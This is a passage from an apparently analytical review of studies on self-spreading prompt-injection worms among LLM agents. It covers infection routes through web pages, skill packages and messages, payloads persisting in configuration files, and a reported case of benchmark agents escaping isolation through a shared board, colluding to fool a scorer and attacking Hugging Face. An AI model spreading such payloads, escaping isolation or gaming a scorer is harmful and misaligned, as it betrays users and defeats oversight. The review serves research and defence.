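| All four | 54% | 81% | 59% | 64.5% |

If these results still hold and the average weights each model equally, the fifth model's rate must be about 57% to bring the average down to 63%.

Skill packages worked best overall, at 81%, but they also had the most help from the experimental setup. Zhang and colleagues list preinstalled skill packages among the parts of the experiment they scripted, so the 81% is weaker evidence of what one agent can do to another than the 59% for direct messages.

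They also conclude that the worm's success does not depend on the harm it carries, but their results contradict this. The worm succeeded in 71% of trials when the harm was collecting information and 59% when it was outside control, a gap of more than four standard errors with 600 trials for each harm. The ranking of harms also changes with the model. On the web route, the worm succeeded against Minimax agents in 42% of trials when the harm was wasted resources and 90% when it was outside control. Against DeepSeek agents, it succeeded in 88% of trials for wasted resources and 60% for outside control.

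All these rates count success within three attempts at each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. The first attempt succeeded 46.5% of the time on average, so the retries added 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the infected agent's ability to change its approach, but they acknowledge that repetition alone would help, since a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. A comparison with an agent that only repeated its first message would separate the two effects.

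### Sender and receiver change together

When only the model was changed, the attack succeeded more than twice as often with Minimax as with Kimi, so susceptibility depends on the model as well as on OpenClaw.

However, the study lists each trial under a single model, which apparently ran both the infected agent and its target. On the direct route, the infected agent writes the message and tries again after a refusal. Minimax's 96% could therefore mean that Minimax agents are easy to persuade, that they are good at persuading, or both. Two invented extremes fit the observed rates equally well:

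| Sender and receiver | If only the receiver matters | If only the sender matters |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax to Minimax (observed) | 96% | 96% |
| Kimi to Kimi (observed) | 31% | 31% |
| Minimax to Kimi | 31% | 96% |
| Kimi to Minimax | 96% | 31% |

If an agent receives messages from infected Minimax agents, switching it to Kimi would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. Testing every pairing of five models, on one route and with one harm, would take 1,250 trials (25 pairings at 50 trials each), fewer than the March version included.

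Some indirect evidence suggests that the receiver matters more than the sender. On the skill route the payload sits in a fixed package, so the sender's writing should matter less, yet Kimi's rate was still far below the others. The models also differed more in accepting the payload than in sending it on. It entered the configuration of 96% of Minimax agents and 65% of Kimi agents. Of those agents, about 99% for Minimax and 85% for Kimi then included it in their answers (again assuming that only agents with the payload in their configuration pass it on). But these last two figures don't measure how well the answers persuade another agent to accept the payload.

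### No clean sender

Every cell of the factorial design contained the worm. There was no arm with a clean sender and none with a harmless message.

This hardly weakens the evidence that the worm caused the infections, because an agent would not meet all three conditions by accident. In the current version, Zhang and colleagues also report that OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped the infection cycle completely. The sandbox is off by default, and none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls enabled.

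A harmless message would be more useful for explaining why the agents complied. A clean agent could request a harmless configuration change in a message of the same length and tone as the worm's. If Kimi agents agreed 96% of the time, their 31% rate for the worm would suggest that they recognise harmful requests. A rate of only 31% for the harmless request would suggest that they are reluctant to change their configuration for anyone. An ability to recognise harmful requests might fail against a better-disguised worm, while a general reluctance would also interfere with legitimate updates.

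### An average over chosen cells

The 63% average weights every cell equally, but no real population has that mixture of models, and an attacker would not choose routes at random. On the direct route, if success depends only on the receiver's model, the rate would be 83% in a population with four Minimax agents for every Kimi agent, and 44% if that ratio were reversed.

The choice of models also affects the average. Zhang and colleagues chose the original four from the ten most used on OpenClaw, but left out Claude models, which were also popular there, because of regional access restrictions and usage policies. The recent Claude models in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding teams resisted infection, so a population with many Claude agents might have a much lower rate. The average still helps compare defences on the same set of cells, but it does not estimate the risk to OpenClaw users.

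The March version nevertheless used its success rates to project an epidemic among 40,000 agents. It assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle, so an infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle if all the agents ran Minimax, and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 if they all ran Kimi. It also assumed that agents mix freely and that nobody ever repairs a configuration file. Under those assumptions, every agent is eventually infected at any success rate above zero, so the projected epidemic follows mostly from the assumptions.

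The Kimi figure of 2.0 is arguably too low for this purpose because it leaves out carriers without symptoms. Counting them would raise it to 2.75. But the testbed gave the worm several attempts in quiet channels. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a strange request.

### Chains of up to five hops

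In the March version, the researchers also tracked the worm from agent to agent, running 30 chains for each route. They restored each target to a clean state before its turn and stopped after five hops.

| Route | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill package | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

On the first two routes, the payload stays in a fixed file and hardly changes from hop to hop. The attacker's file does the copying, like the outside service in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. On the direct route, each agent rewrote the message, and the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative along the chain.

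The averages fit this account. If every hop on the direct route had a 74% chance of success, chains with a limit of five would average only 2.2 hops. An average of 3.0 suggests that the early hops usually succeeded and the failures came later. But if the chain length includes the seed agent, a constant rate would also give about 3.0, and the averages would not be evidence of decay.

### Other frameworks and a live network

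Zhang and colleagues take the results on Hermes Agent as confirming that the weakness lies in the general design of autonomous agents. Two frameworks are a small sample for such a broad claim. An attack that works on both also doesn't show that an infected agent on one framework can infect an agent on the other.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, did test a jump between frameworks. They attacked three, which they keep anonymous while the developers work on fixes. The agents wake at regular intervals to check for work, so an infected agent can spread the payload without a prompt from a person. Starting from a single message, the worm made three hops within each framework and three in a chain that crossed between frameworks.

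They also cut the link between agents, a control that AgentWorm's factorial design lacks. In one framework, switching off messaging left the payload in the first agent but stopped it from spreading. When file writing was switched off instead, the payload spread but did not persist.

Zha and Wang report most results as ticks in a table without giving the number of trials, which weakens their study. They give a 100% success rate for both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and infer that the problem lies mainly in the architecture. But in a ten-trial experiment, a worm with a true success rate of 74% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AgentWorm's success rates, which range from 40% to 84% on a single framework, are better evidence and suggest that the model matters a great deal.

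Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had built up weeks of conversations and reputations. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one malicious message to one agent in a test group of six. The message reached all six, and each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits.

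If those six hops passed through every agent once and returned to the first, the agents probably did not choose their targets at random. With five possible targets at each step, random choices would produce such a circuit less than 1% of the time. The agents may have followed the order of the directory or avoided earlier recipients.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne et al., 2026) later reported that single messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The original account reports six agents, so the higher figure appears to be the size of the platform rather than the size of the outbreak.

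One agent on the platform also wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. If the post caused those refusals, the defence spread from agent to agent as well. But the attacks had also set off a wider discussion on the platform, and Microsoft Research had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen the manifesto.

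## Apparent spread on real networks: Moltbook and the Hugging Face attack

In the Microsoft Research test, the researchers chose which agent received the malicious message, but on a public network nobody controls that, and analysts have only the records the agents leave. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, the forum's agents were debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

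Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for payloads like those they had built in the lab. They started with 1.4 million posts written up to March 18, 2026. Removing those that mentioned a heavily spammed crypto token left 0.7 million. A keyword filter then found about 35,000 posts with phrases typical of self-spreading messages or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as genuine attempts to spread something.

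To see whether any of the attempts had worked, the researchers looked for other posts that shared a link or an unusual name with an attempt, repeated ten words in a row from it, or closely resembled it overall. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. A single agent or a small group had written most of the posts in each cluster that at first looked like an outbreak.

### Seven accounts and an invitation

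The most prominent cluster promoted m/askmoltys, one of the forum's topic pages. The message invited agents to write there about daily life with their humans. It also asked them to repeat the invitation in future posts and save that rule in memory, so an agent that complied would have become a new source of the invitation.

Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted the posts by account and found that seven accounts, probably all controlled by one person, posted at the same steady rate and wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents accepted the invitation, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. If these agents had been recruiting one another, their posts should have continued. The seven accounts were therefore a common source, and the payload travelled at most one hop from them.

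The researchers conclude that there was no true transmission, which is slightly too strong. An agent that posts because it read another account's invitation meets the definition of transmission, even if the chain ends there. The timing rules out a self-sustaining chain, but short chains could have escaped notice. If each recruit brought in 0.2 others on average, then for every 100 agents that the seven accounts recruited directly, another 25 would have joined at later hops (20, then 4, then about 1). Posting would still have died out soon after those accounts stopped.

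It is also a single coincidence. A change on the forum could have ended both kinds of posting, and agents were leaving anyway. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the data.

Crustafarianism is a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts in this cluster too, but other agents stayed active for a while after that agent slowed down. The posts urged agents to recruit others and to install a package that rewrote their standing instructions and memory, but fewer than ten of the posts with the installation instruction came from other posters. The religion was also well known among people, so some owners may have read about it in the news and signed their agents up, which would be common exposure.

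None of this gives an infection rate, because the posts show which agents wrote something but not which agents read the invitation and ignored it. The keyword filter would also have missed a payload that contains no explicit request to spread it, such as the number in Thought Virus. Still, the absence of a large outbreak fits the researchers' tests, in which their payloads mostly failed on a simulated social network.

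### How many of the agents were acting alone?

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents whose owners were prompting them. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to check the forum. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while an owner may intervene at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

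Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

The test probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent that wakes regularly may not post every time. If it posts with probability *p* at each waking, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its wakings would score 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them.

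A long interruption distorts the score even more. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except for one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.1 if the gap were included and would count as human-influenced.

The shutdown also provided the main check on the method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main classification. The check is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but they did not necessarily dictate what their agents wrote. Promotional wording and the owners' profiles showed no relation to posting times.

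The study's other findings do not depend on the thresholds. Four accounts, posting within a second of one another, wrote 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their origins. Four began with irregular accounts, one had a mixed pattern, and one followed suggestions in the platform's own instruction file, which is a clear case of common exposure because every agent reads that file.

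A shared owner can also make it look as if behavior is spreading between agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. If an owner gives 88 agents the same new instruction, all 88 accounts change together without influencing one another.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

The second record is much more detailed. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared software store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning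 and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents picked out excerpts for the investigators to inspect, and the investigators warn that the agents made errors.

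Nobody had planted a payload. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets. These agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about how the scorer worked.

At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Early on July 11, one agent reported a way into the company's systems and another confirmed it. Participation then rose above 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. This share reflects uptake better than 700 out of 1,200 does, because most of the other 500 agents were probably not using the board at the time.

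It is hard to tell whether reading the board changed what these agents did, because METR's transcripts cover only agents that used it. A comparison with agents that never found the board would help, but without transcripts from the tens of thousands of other agents, we can't tell how many of them tried to attack Hugging Face on their own.

Even with those transcripts, simply comparing board users with other agents would be misleading. Agents found the board by exploring their surroundings, and an agent with an impossible task had more reason both to explore and to cheat. Board users would probably have misbehaved more than other agents even if the board had been blank. This is the problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe, and here the trait that affects both an agent's contacts and its conduct is the impossible task. The agents were also very similar, since about 95% of those in the attack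 ran one OpenAI research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The reflection problem

Economists faced a version of this difficulty in studies of schools and neighbourhoods. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) calls it the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from the movements which was causing the other. Similarly, a group's average behaviour may influence its members, but it is also made up of their behaviour.

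Manski separates three reasons why members of a group behave alike. In an endogenous effect, an agent on the board would attack because other agents are attacking. In a contextual effect, it would attack because of what the others are like, for instance because they have large budgets and can offer help. In a correlated effect, the agents would all attack because they share a model and a kind of task.

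A simple equation shows why the final share of attackers cannot settle the matter. Let *m* be the share of the group that joins, *a* the probability that an agent would join if nobody else did, and *b* the strength of the group's influence. If all the agents are alike, each joins with probability *a* + *bm*, and this must equal *m*. Therefore

*m* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

A share of 90% fits *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0, where the agents did not influence one another, as well as it fits *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 0.9, where only 9% would have joined without the others' influence.

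Timing helps somewhat in detecting influence, because participation on the board was still changing. Manski accepts that a group's earlier behaviour can reveal influence while the group has not yet settled, if the researcher knows how long influence takes to act. But Shalizi and Thomas show that a delay alone is not enough. If two agents have the same model and the same impossible task, one may attack at eight o'clock and the other at nine. The earlier attack helps predict the later one even if the second agent never heard of it, because it is evidence of how that model responds to that task.

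A common remedy is to compare units that are as alike as possible apart from their exposure. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) did this in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* for 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, some of whom adopted a new mobile service. They matched users whose friends had adopted the service with similar users whose friends had not. Methods without matching overstated influence by 300% to 700%, and similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

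Matching can control only for recorded traits, but agents are unusually well suited to it. Several agents in the OpenAI runs had the same task. An analyst could compare an agent that found the board with a copy that missed it but had the same model, task, budget and starting time. Chance differences in the models' output would explain some of the discoveries, so the comparison would be fairly convincing. However, METR did not have the transcripts of the copies that missed the board.

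### Why a steep curve proves little

Participation in the attack started low, shot up and levelled off near its maximum. Contagion produces this S-shape, but so can a common source.

The standard warning comes from a study of doctors. In the 1950s, Coleman, Katz and Menzel followed the adoption of the antibiotic tetracycline in four Midwestern towns, and their book *Medical Innovation* became a classic account of how a new practice spreads between colleagues. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) added data on the drug companies' advertising, and the evidence for contagion disappeared once they accounted for it.

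Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors never talk to one another and that advertising grows steadily. In month *t*, a doctor who has not yet adopted the drug does so at a rate of 0.02*t* per month. The share of adopters is then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*t*²)

This gives 9% after three months, 39% after seven, 76% after twelve and 94% after seventeen. The curve is S-shaped because the advertising gets stronger while fewer and fewer doctors are left to adopt.

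In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents might have read the same post reporting a way in and joined independently. That would still be transmission, because an agent wrote the post, but only one hop from one source. A long chain in which each new attacker recruited others could produce the same curve of agents joining over time.

### What the message logs can rule out

Unlike Moltbook's posts, METR's logs show what agents read and how they reasoned. Researchers can therefore use them to rule out some explanations that they couldn't rule out from a curve of apparent spread. A message cannot have caused anything an agent did before reading it, and it cannot have influenced an agent that never received it, directly or through others.

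Agents had been leaving one another messages on the board in June, but OpenAI says it erased them all on July 6. Agents in the new runs were communicating again by July 8. They cannot have learned this from the erased messages, so the habit of building boards looks like an example of shared susceptibility. They may have acquired it in training, where agents had been using such boards since May.

Logs can also be used to distinguish copying from independent invention. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, and another did so about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. Later, an agent inspected another agent's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention, and made its own. Only the last case is clear evidence of transmission, although all three would look the same in a count of mailboxes.

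The best evidence that messages changed conduct is behaviour that would make no sense without a board. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, in order to send the results to others. An isolated agent has nobody to send them to, so the baseline rate should be close to zero. One reluctant agent appears to have decided to go ahead after another pressed it to keep its promise. Messages could also restrain agents. An agent that was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the board first, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. (It already had doubts, so it might have held back anyway.)

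METR had AI models label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited a wish to help peers, with some giving more than one reason. The board may have led more than a quarter of them to join, because an agent that wanted information about the scorer for its task could still have learned from the board that Hugging Face was a place to look. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

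These labels are weaker evidence than the order of events. The investigators did not have time to check them closely, and an agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, the logs make it very likely that many agents went to this target at this time because of the board, using access that other agents had found. The logs don't show how many of those agents would have cheated in some other way without the board.

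The attack also had a sudden stop, as m/askmoltys did. Activity dropped sharply early on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. The silence of seven accounts on Moltbook was informative because other agents could have carried on without them. In the attack, many of the followers stopped along with the coordinators, so the drop is little evidence of whether the attack still depended on the coordinators.

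## Which controls the experiments had and what their numbers can bear

The table compares the six main laboratory studies on six controls that help separate transmission from other explanations. "Partial" means the researchers removed only some of the routes, or ran something close to the control without reporting the comparison. "Absent" means the design did not include the control. "Not reported" means the account of the main experiments does not mention it.

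| Study | No seed | Placebo message | Cut link | Non-replicating payload | Source that is not an agent | Change of model | Who copies the payload | What counts as infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Smith, Gu and colleagues | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Software | An agent with the picture writes the exact harmful sentence |
| Morris II, Cohen and colleagues | Partial | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Partial | Partial | Model, on instruction | The email is in the store; runs are scored on retrieval, exact copying and a leak |
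| Prompt Infection, Lee and Tiwari | Not reported | Not reported | Partial | Present | Not reported | Partial | Model, on instruction | The last agent gives the malicious output, or three agents complete a data theft |
| Thought Virus, Weckbecker and colleagues | Partial | Present | Partial | Not reported | Partial | Partial | Model, on instruction | No rule for a single agent; the measure is how often agents name the target animal |
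| *AgentWorm* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Model, after persuasion; a fixed file on two routes | Keywords in the configuration, a trace of the harmful action and the payload in a reply |
| Mind Viruses, Papadopoulos and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Partial | Not reported | Partial | Partial | Model, after persuasion | A judge model finds clear advocacy in the memory file or, in chains, instructions to spread the idea |

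Only two of the 36 entries are "present", and both studies needed the control to answer their question. Weckbecker and colleagues needed the random-number messages because every model names some favourite animal, and Lee and Tiwari needed their control because they wanted to know what self-replication adds.

AgentWorm is missing the most controls, but the gaps barely weaken its main claim because its definition of infection is so strict. Its sandbox test partly substitutes for a control that cuts the link between agents. The messages still arrived, but the target could not save the payload, so the test shows that the worm needs the configuration file.

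The missing unseeded run matters more for Mind Viruses. The researchers also passed ideological payloads along ten-hop chains, in which agents infected at one hop talked to new agents at the next. An agent in these chains counted as infected if its files held something likely to be passed on, whatever the content. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the infection rate held steady for some payloads even as the original ideology faded. Two idle agents with empty memories might sometimes invent a creed and save it for their successors, and only a chain without a seed would show how often. (Some late messages keep a phrase from the payload, which is good evidence of descent in those cases.)

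Every study tried more than one model, but every entry for that control is "partial" because the researchers either switched all the agents to another model at once or, in Agent Smith's mixed population, tuned the picture on both models beforehand.

What a success rate measures depends on how the payload is copied (see the copying column). In Agent Smith the rate of spread depends on an album search, while in Mind Viruses it depends on whether one agent can persuade another. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that in worms that spread through retrieval memory, the architecture does the copying. That is true of Agent Smith, but in Morris II the model has to write the payload out again.

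### Many agents, few payloads

*AgentWorm* describes its 2,250 trials as independent because the researchers reset the environment before each one. Resetting stops one trial from affecting the next, but trials with the same payload and model still tend to turn out alike. For example, the worm succeeded against GLM-5 on the first attempt in 48% of trials. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded in 86% of trials, but the actual figure was 56%. Most trials that failed on the first attempt also failed on both retries.

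The design effect measures how much information this likeness costs. If *m* agents receive each payload, and the results for agents with the same payload have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average infection rate grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of agents by this factor gives the effective sample size. Suppose an experiment gives five payloads to 20 agents each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 agents carry as much information as about 15 independent ones. If 60% of them become infected, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points instead of 10. (The same formula reduced the 200 animal questions in Thought Virus to about 18.)

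Adding agents without adding payloads hardly increases the effective sample size. With five payloads and ρ at 0.3, it cannot exceed 5/0.3, or about 17, whereas 100 payloads with one agent each would give an effective sample size of 100. Gu and colleagues averaged most of their results over five harmful sentences, but their largest runs, including the one with a million agents, used only one. At the same correlation, a million agents with one payload provide no more information about such payloads in general than about three independent observations.

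We can roughly estimate ρ, the correlation between trials in the same cell, from the published AgentWorm results. Success rates in the 45 cells range from 16% to 98%, and after allowing for chance variation within cells, we calculate that ρ is about 0.27. With 50 trials per cell, the design effect is about 14, so the 2,250 trials give about as much precision as 160 independent ones. This raises the margin of error around the 63% average from 2 percentage points to nearly 8.

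Even that is optimistic for predicting how the worm would do against other models, because the cells cover only five models. If those five were a random sample, which they were not, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 41% to 85%.

This correction matters when generalising the results to other worms or other models. It matters less for estimating how often this particular worm succeeds against GLM-5 by direct message, because the repeated trials in each cell are close to independent. With 50 trials per cell, the margin of error is at most 14 percentage points.

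The natural unit of analysis in an outbreak is the run, however many agents it contains, because one early failure can delay every later infection. The chains in Mind Viruses have a similar problem. At each hop, Papadopoulos and colleagues divided a fixed number of conversations among the agents infected at the previous hop. If only one agent had caught the payload, every new target met a copy of that agent. They acknowledge that their error bars treat the previous hop's outcome as fixed and that the real variation at later hops is probably larger.

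### Payloads picked for success

Most of these studies tested payloads that had already done well. Gu and colleagues tuned their pictures, Weckbecker and colleagues kept the ten best numbers out of 1,000, and Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved their payloads over several generations, keeping the ones that scored best. Lee and Tiwari wrote theirs by hand and do not say how many drafts they discarded.

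Choosing the payload with the best score also selects for good luck. Suppose researchers test 20 payloads 20 times each, and every payload has a true infection rate of 50%. Chance alone will lift the best score to about 70%, and on a retest the winner will probably fall back to around 50%, an effect called regression to the mean.

If the payloads really differ, the winner keeps part of its lead:

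expected retest score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between payloads. If the average score is 50%, the winning score is 80% and *r* is 0.5, the expected score on a retest is 65%.

Something like this may have happened in Mind Viruses. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored ideological payloads on two-hop chains, and many of the high-scoring payloads lost their ideology on longer chains. They attribute the loss to agents rewording the message and blending it with their existing instructions. Their transcripts support this, but payloads that first scored high by luck would also tend to do worse when tested again. Rerunning the high-scoring payloads on new two-hop chains would separate the two explanations, because extra hops could not cause a drop there.

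Testing the winner again on a fresh test set solves the problem of luck, because its luck in the first test does not carry over. Agent Smith did this well. Gu and colleagues recorded 1,024 ordinary chats, used half to tune the picture and the rest to choose among versions of it, then released the chosen version among new agents. In a preliminary comparison of four tuning methods, the chosen version always spread further than versions taken at four fixed points in the tuning, so the selection found better pictures as well as lucky ones. With one method, the chosen version had infected 59% of agents by round 16, and the best of the other four had infected 39%.

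Only the new agents' personalities and albums were different. They ran the same model with the same chat instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how well the picture would work in another chat system.

A fresh test gives a fair rate for the chosen payload, but that rate may be much higher than a typical payload's. It is often more useful to a defender, because attackers select their payloads too. But failed attempts also help show how hard an attack is to build. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not breed a payload that made Claude Haiku 4.5 agents pass on an instruction to steal secrets, and even payloads for harmless actions failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

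The choice of payload can also change how well a defence appears to work. Lee and Tiwari tested a method called marking, which adds a special symbol to help the model distinguish the user's words from other agents' words. Marking stopped every attack at first, but after the researchers adapted the payload, 76% of attacks succeeded. Both figures are correct, but they reflect different amounts of work by the attacker.

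### One experiment, several infection rates

AgentWorm also reports that restricting the shell commands agents could run cut the overall success rate from 65% to zero, because the harmful action never ran. But 75% of agents still saved the payload in their configuration, and 70% included it in their replies. By the study's definition, no agent was infected, although most could spread the worm.

The scoring methods are prone to different errors. Exact matching produces almost no false alarms but misses small variations. In Agent Smith's three failed runs, the agents' outputs at round 31 still scored 0.58 to 0.83 for overlap with the target sentences, where 1 is a perfect match.

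A search for keywords can make the opposite mistake. In one Mind Viruses conversation, a healthy agent persuaded an infected one to clean up its files. The recovered agent then wrote itself a warning that named the payload and described its tricks. A keyword search would probably have called that agent infected, while a judge model could recognise the warning for what it was. (AgentWorm's other two conditions protect it from most errors of this kind.)

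Judge models can also give misleading scores. Papadopoulos and colleagues had them read the agents' memory files because judging whole transcripts or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisier results. But in an experiment with a payload about AI welfare, agents running DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to memory, apparently because they handled the tools poorly, so their low score is weak evidence that they rejected the idea.

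These errors can reverse a ranking. If a strict measure detects 60% of infections and never raises a false alarm, an outbreak that has infected 70% of agents will score 42%. If a loose measure detects every infection but also flags 10% of healthy agents, a smaller outbreak of 40% will score 46%. (All the figures are invented.)

Even with perfect scoring, the studies' success rates would measure different events. Morris II's one-in-five rate is per generated email, while AgentWorm's 63% is per target after up to three attempts. If each email had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five emails would succeed 67% of the time, which is above AgentWorm's rate. Ranking the worms by these percentages would therefore be meaningless.

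### The argument from a distinctive payload

The researchers have a strong case for contagion even without the missing controls, because they built a closed system, planted something in it that no agent would produce by chance, and later found it in other agents. Hydrologists trace underground water in a similar way, by putting dye in one well and looking for it in others. They don't need to randomize the wells, because the dye could only have reached the others through the underground water.

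A single clear case is enough to establish transmission when three conditions hold: the payload is too unusual for agents to invent independently, the system offers no outside route to it, and the test can recognise a copy. Because the claim is only that transmission can happen, neither the design effect nor the researchers' choice of their best payload matters.

This reasoning applies to much of the evidence, including Agent Smith's picture, the word-for-word copies in the Morris II chains, AgentWorm's direct messages, and a Mind Viruses payload that made agents save an advertisement for an invented cryptocurrency. In those cases, a run without a seed would almost certainly have produced only zeros.

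When a behaviour is common, finding it in a second agent does not show that it spread from the first. An email assistant may reveal a phone number without a worm, and an agent may cheat on an impossible test without another agent's involvement. The experimenter has to show that the behaviour became more frequent, which requires a baseline and enough independent observations to measure the difference.

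Paraphrased ideas are harder to classify. In one Mind Viruses chain, a payload about American dominance included the claim that the agents' existence depended on the American technology industry. By a late hop, the message was about the stability of the Linux system they ran on. Someone with the whole chain can follow the changes, but the final message alone would look like something an agent might write unprompted. Style is no better as a marker. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same talk of consciousness, resonance and persistence in payloads with quite different content, so two agents that both write about resonance may do so only because they run on a model that tends to write that way.

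A distinctive payload can also show where an infection began without showing its path or how many hops it took. In one of the Mind Viruses coding teams, an infected agent wrote a program that inserted the payload's text into every file in the shared folder. The text certainly originated with the seed agent, but any agent that later repeated it could have picked it up from another agent's message or from one of those files.

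Nor does the argument show how much the sender matters. Dye shows that water flowed between two wells, but not how much the first contributed to the second. Mind Viruses offers some evidence on this, from chains in which agents passed on harmful actions. The researchers sorted agents by how they carried the payload and recorded whether each conversation infected its target:

| Sender | Target infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Target did not take it up |
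|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, payload in standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, payload in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

In conversations where the sender passed the payload on, the targets became infected 62%, 71% and 55% of the time. Most of the gap between the last group and the others therefore seems to come from agents failing to spread the payload, and much less from agents being unpersuasive when they did spread it. But the later agents chose where to save the payload. An agent that saved it in a minor file may have been less convinced from the start, or may have received a weaker version of the message, and either could explain why it infected fewer targets.

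## What randomized exposure would have added

The gap in Mind Viruses between payloads in standing instructions and payloads in other files is hard to interpret because the agents chose the files themselves. Randomly assigning which agents receive an infected message removes this kind of doubt, because the groups then differ beforehand only by chance, and an experimenter can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce. Agent Smith paired its agents at random, which randomized their exposure.

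### One message and four groups

Suppose an experimenter starts 400 agents that run the same model but have different memories and tasks. Each agent works alone in a closed environment, and the experimenter randomly assigns what it receives. All the results are invented.

| What the agent receives | Infected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The payload, in a message from an infected peer | 44 |
| A placebo message from a clean peer | 4 |
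| The same payload, in a document | 40 |
| No message | 4 |

The exposure effect is the difference between the first two groups, 44% − 4% = 40 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(0.44 × 0.56 + 0.04 × 0.96)/100] ≈ 10 points

so the true effect is probably between 30 and 50 points. The placebo group did no worse than the group with no message, which suggests that hearing from a colleague is harmless in itself.

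The peer-specific effect is the rate when the payload comes from a peer minus the rate when the same payload is in a document, 44% − 40% = 4 points. The margin of error is about 14 points, because both rates are near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so the true effect could be anywhere from −10 to +18 points.

The payload raised infections from 4 to 40 even when no agent sent it, so these agents are vulnerable to the text itself. There is little sign that they are more vulnerable when it comes from a peer. Infected peers still spread the payload, since about 40 of the 44 infections would not have happened without their messages. But teaching agents to distrust their peers would leave the documents as dangerous as before, so it would be better to screen text from every source.

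The data can't exclude an effect of 18 points, which would matter a great deal in an outbreak, so the trial does not show that the peer makes no difference. An experimenter would need about 2,400 agents per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, by the sample-size formula used for the lion answers in Thought Virus.

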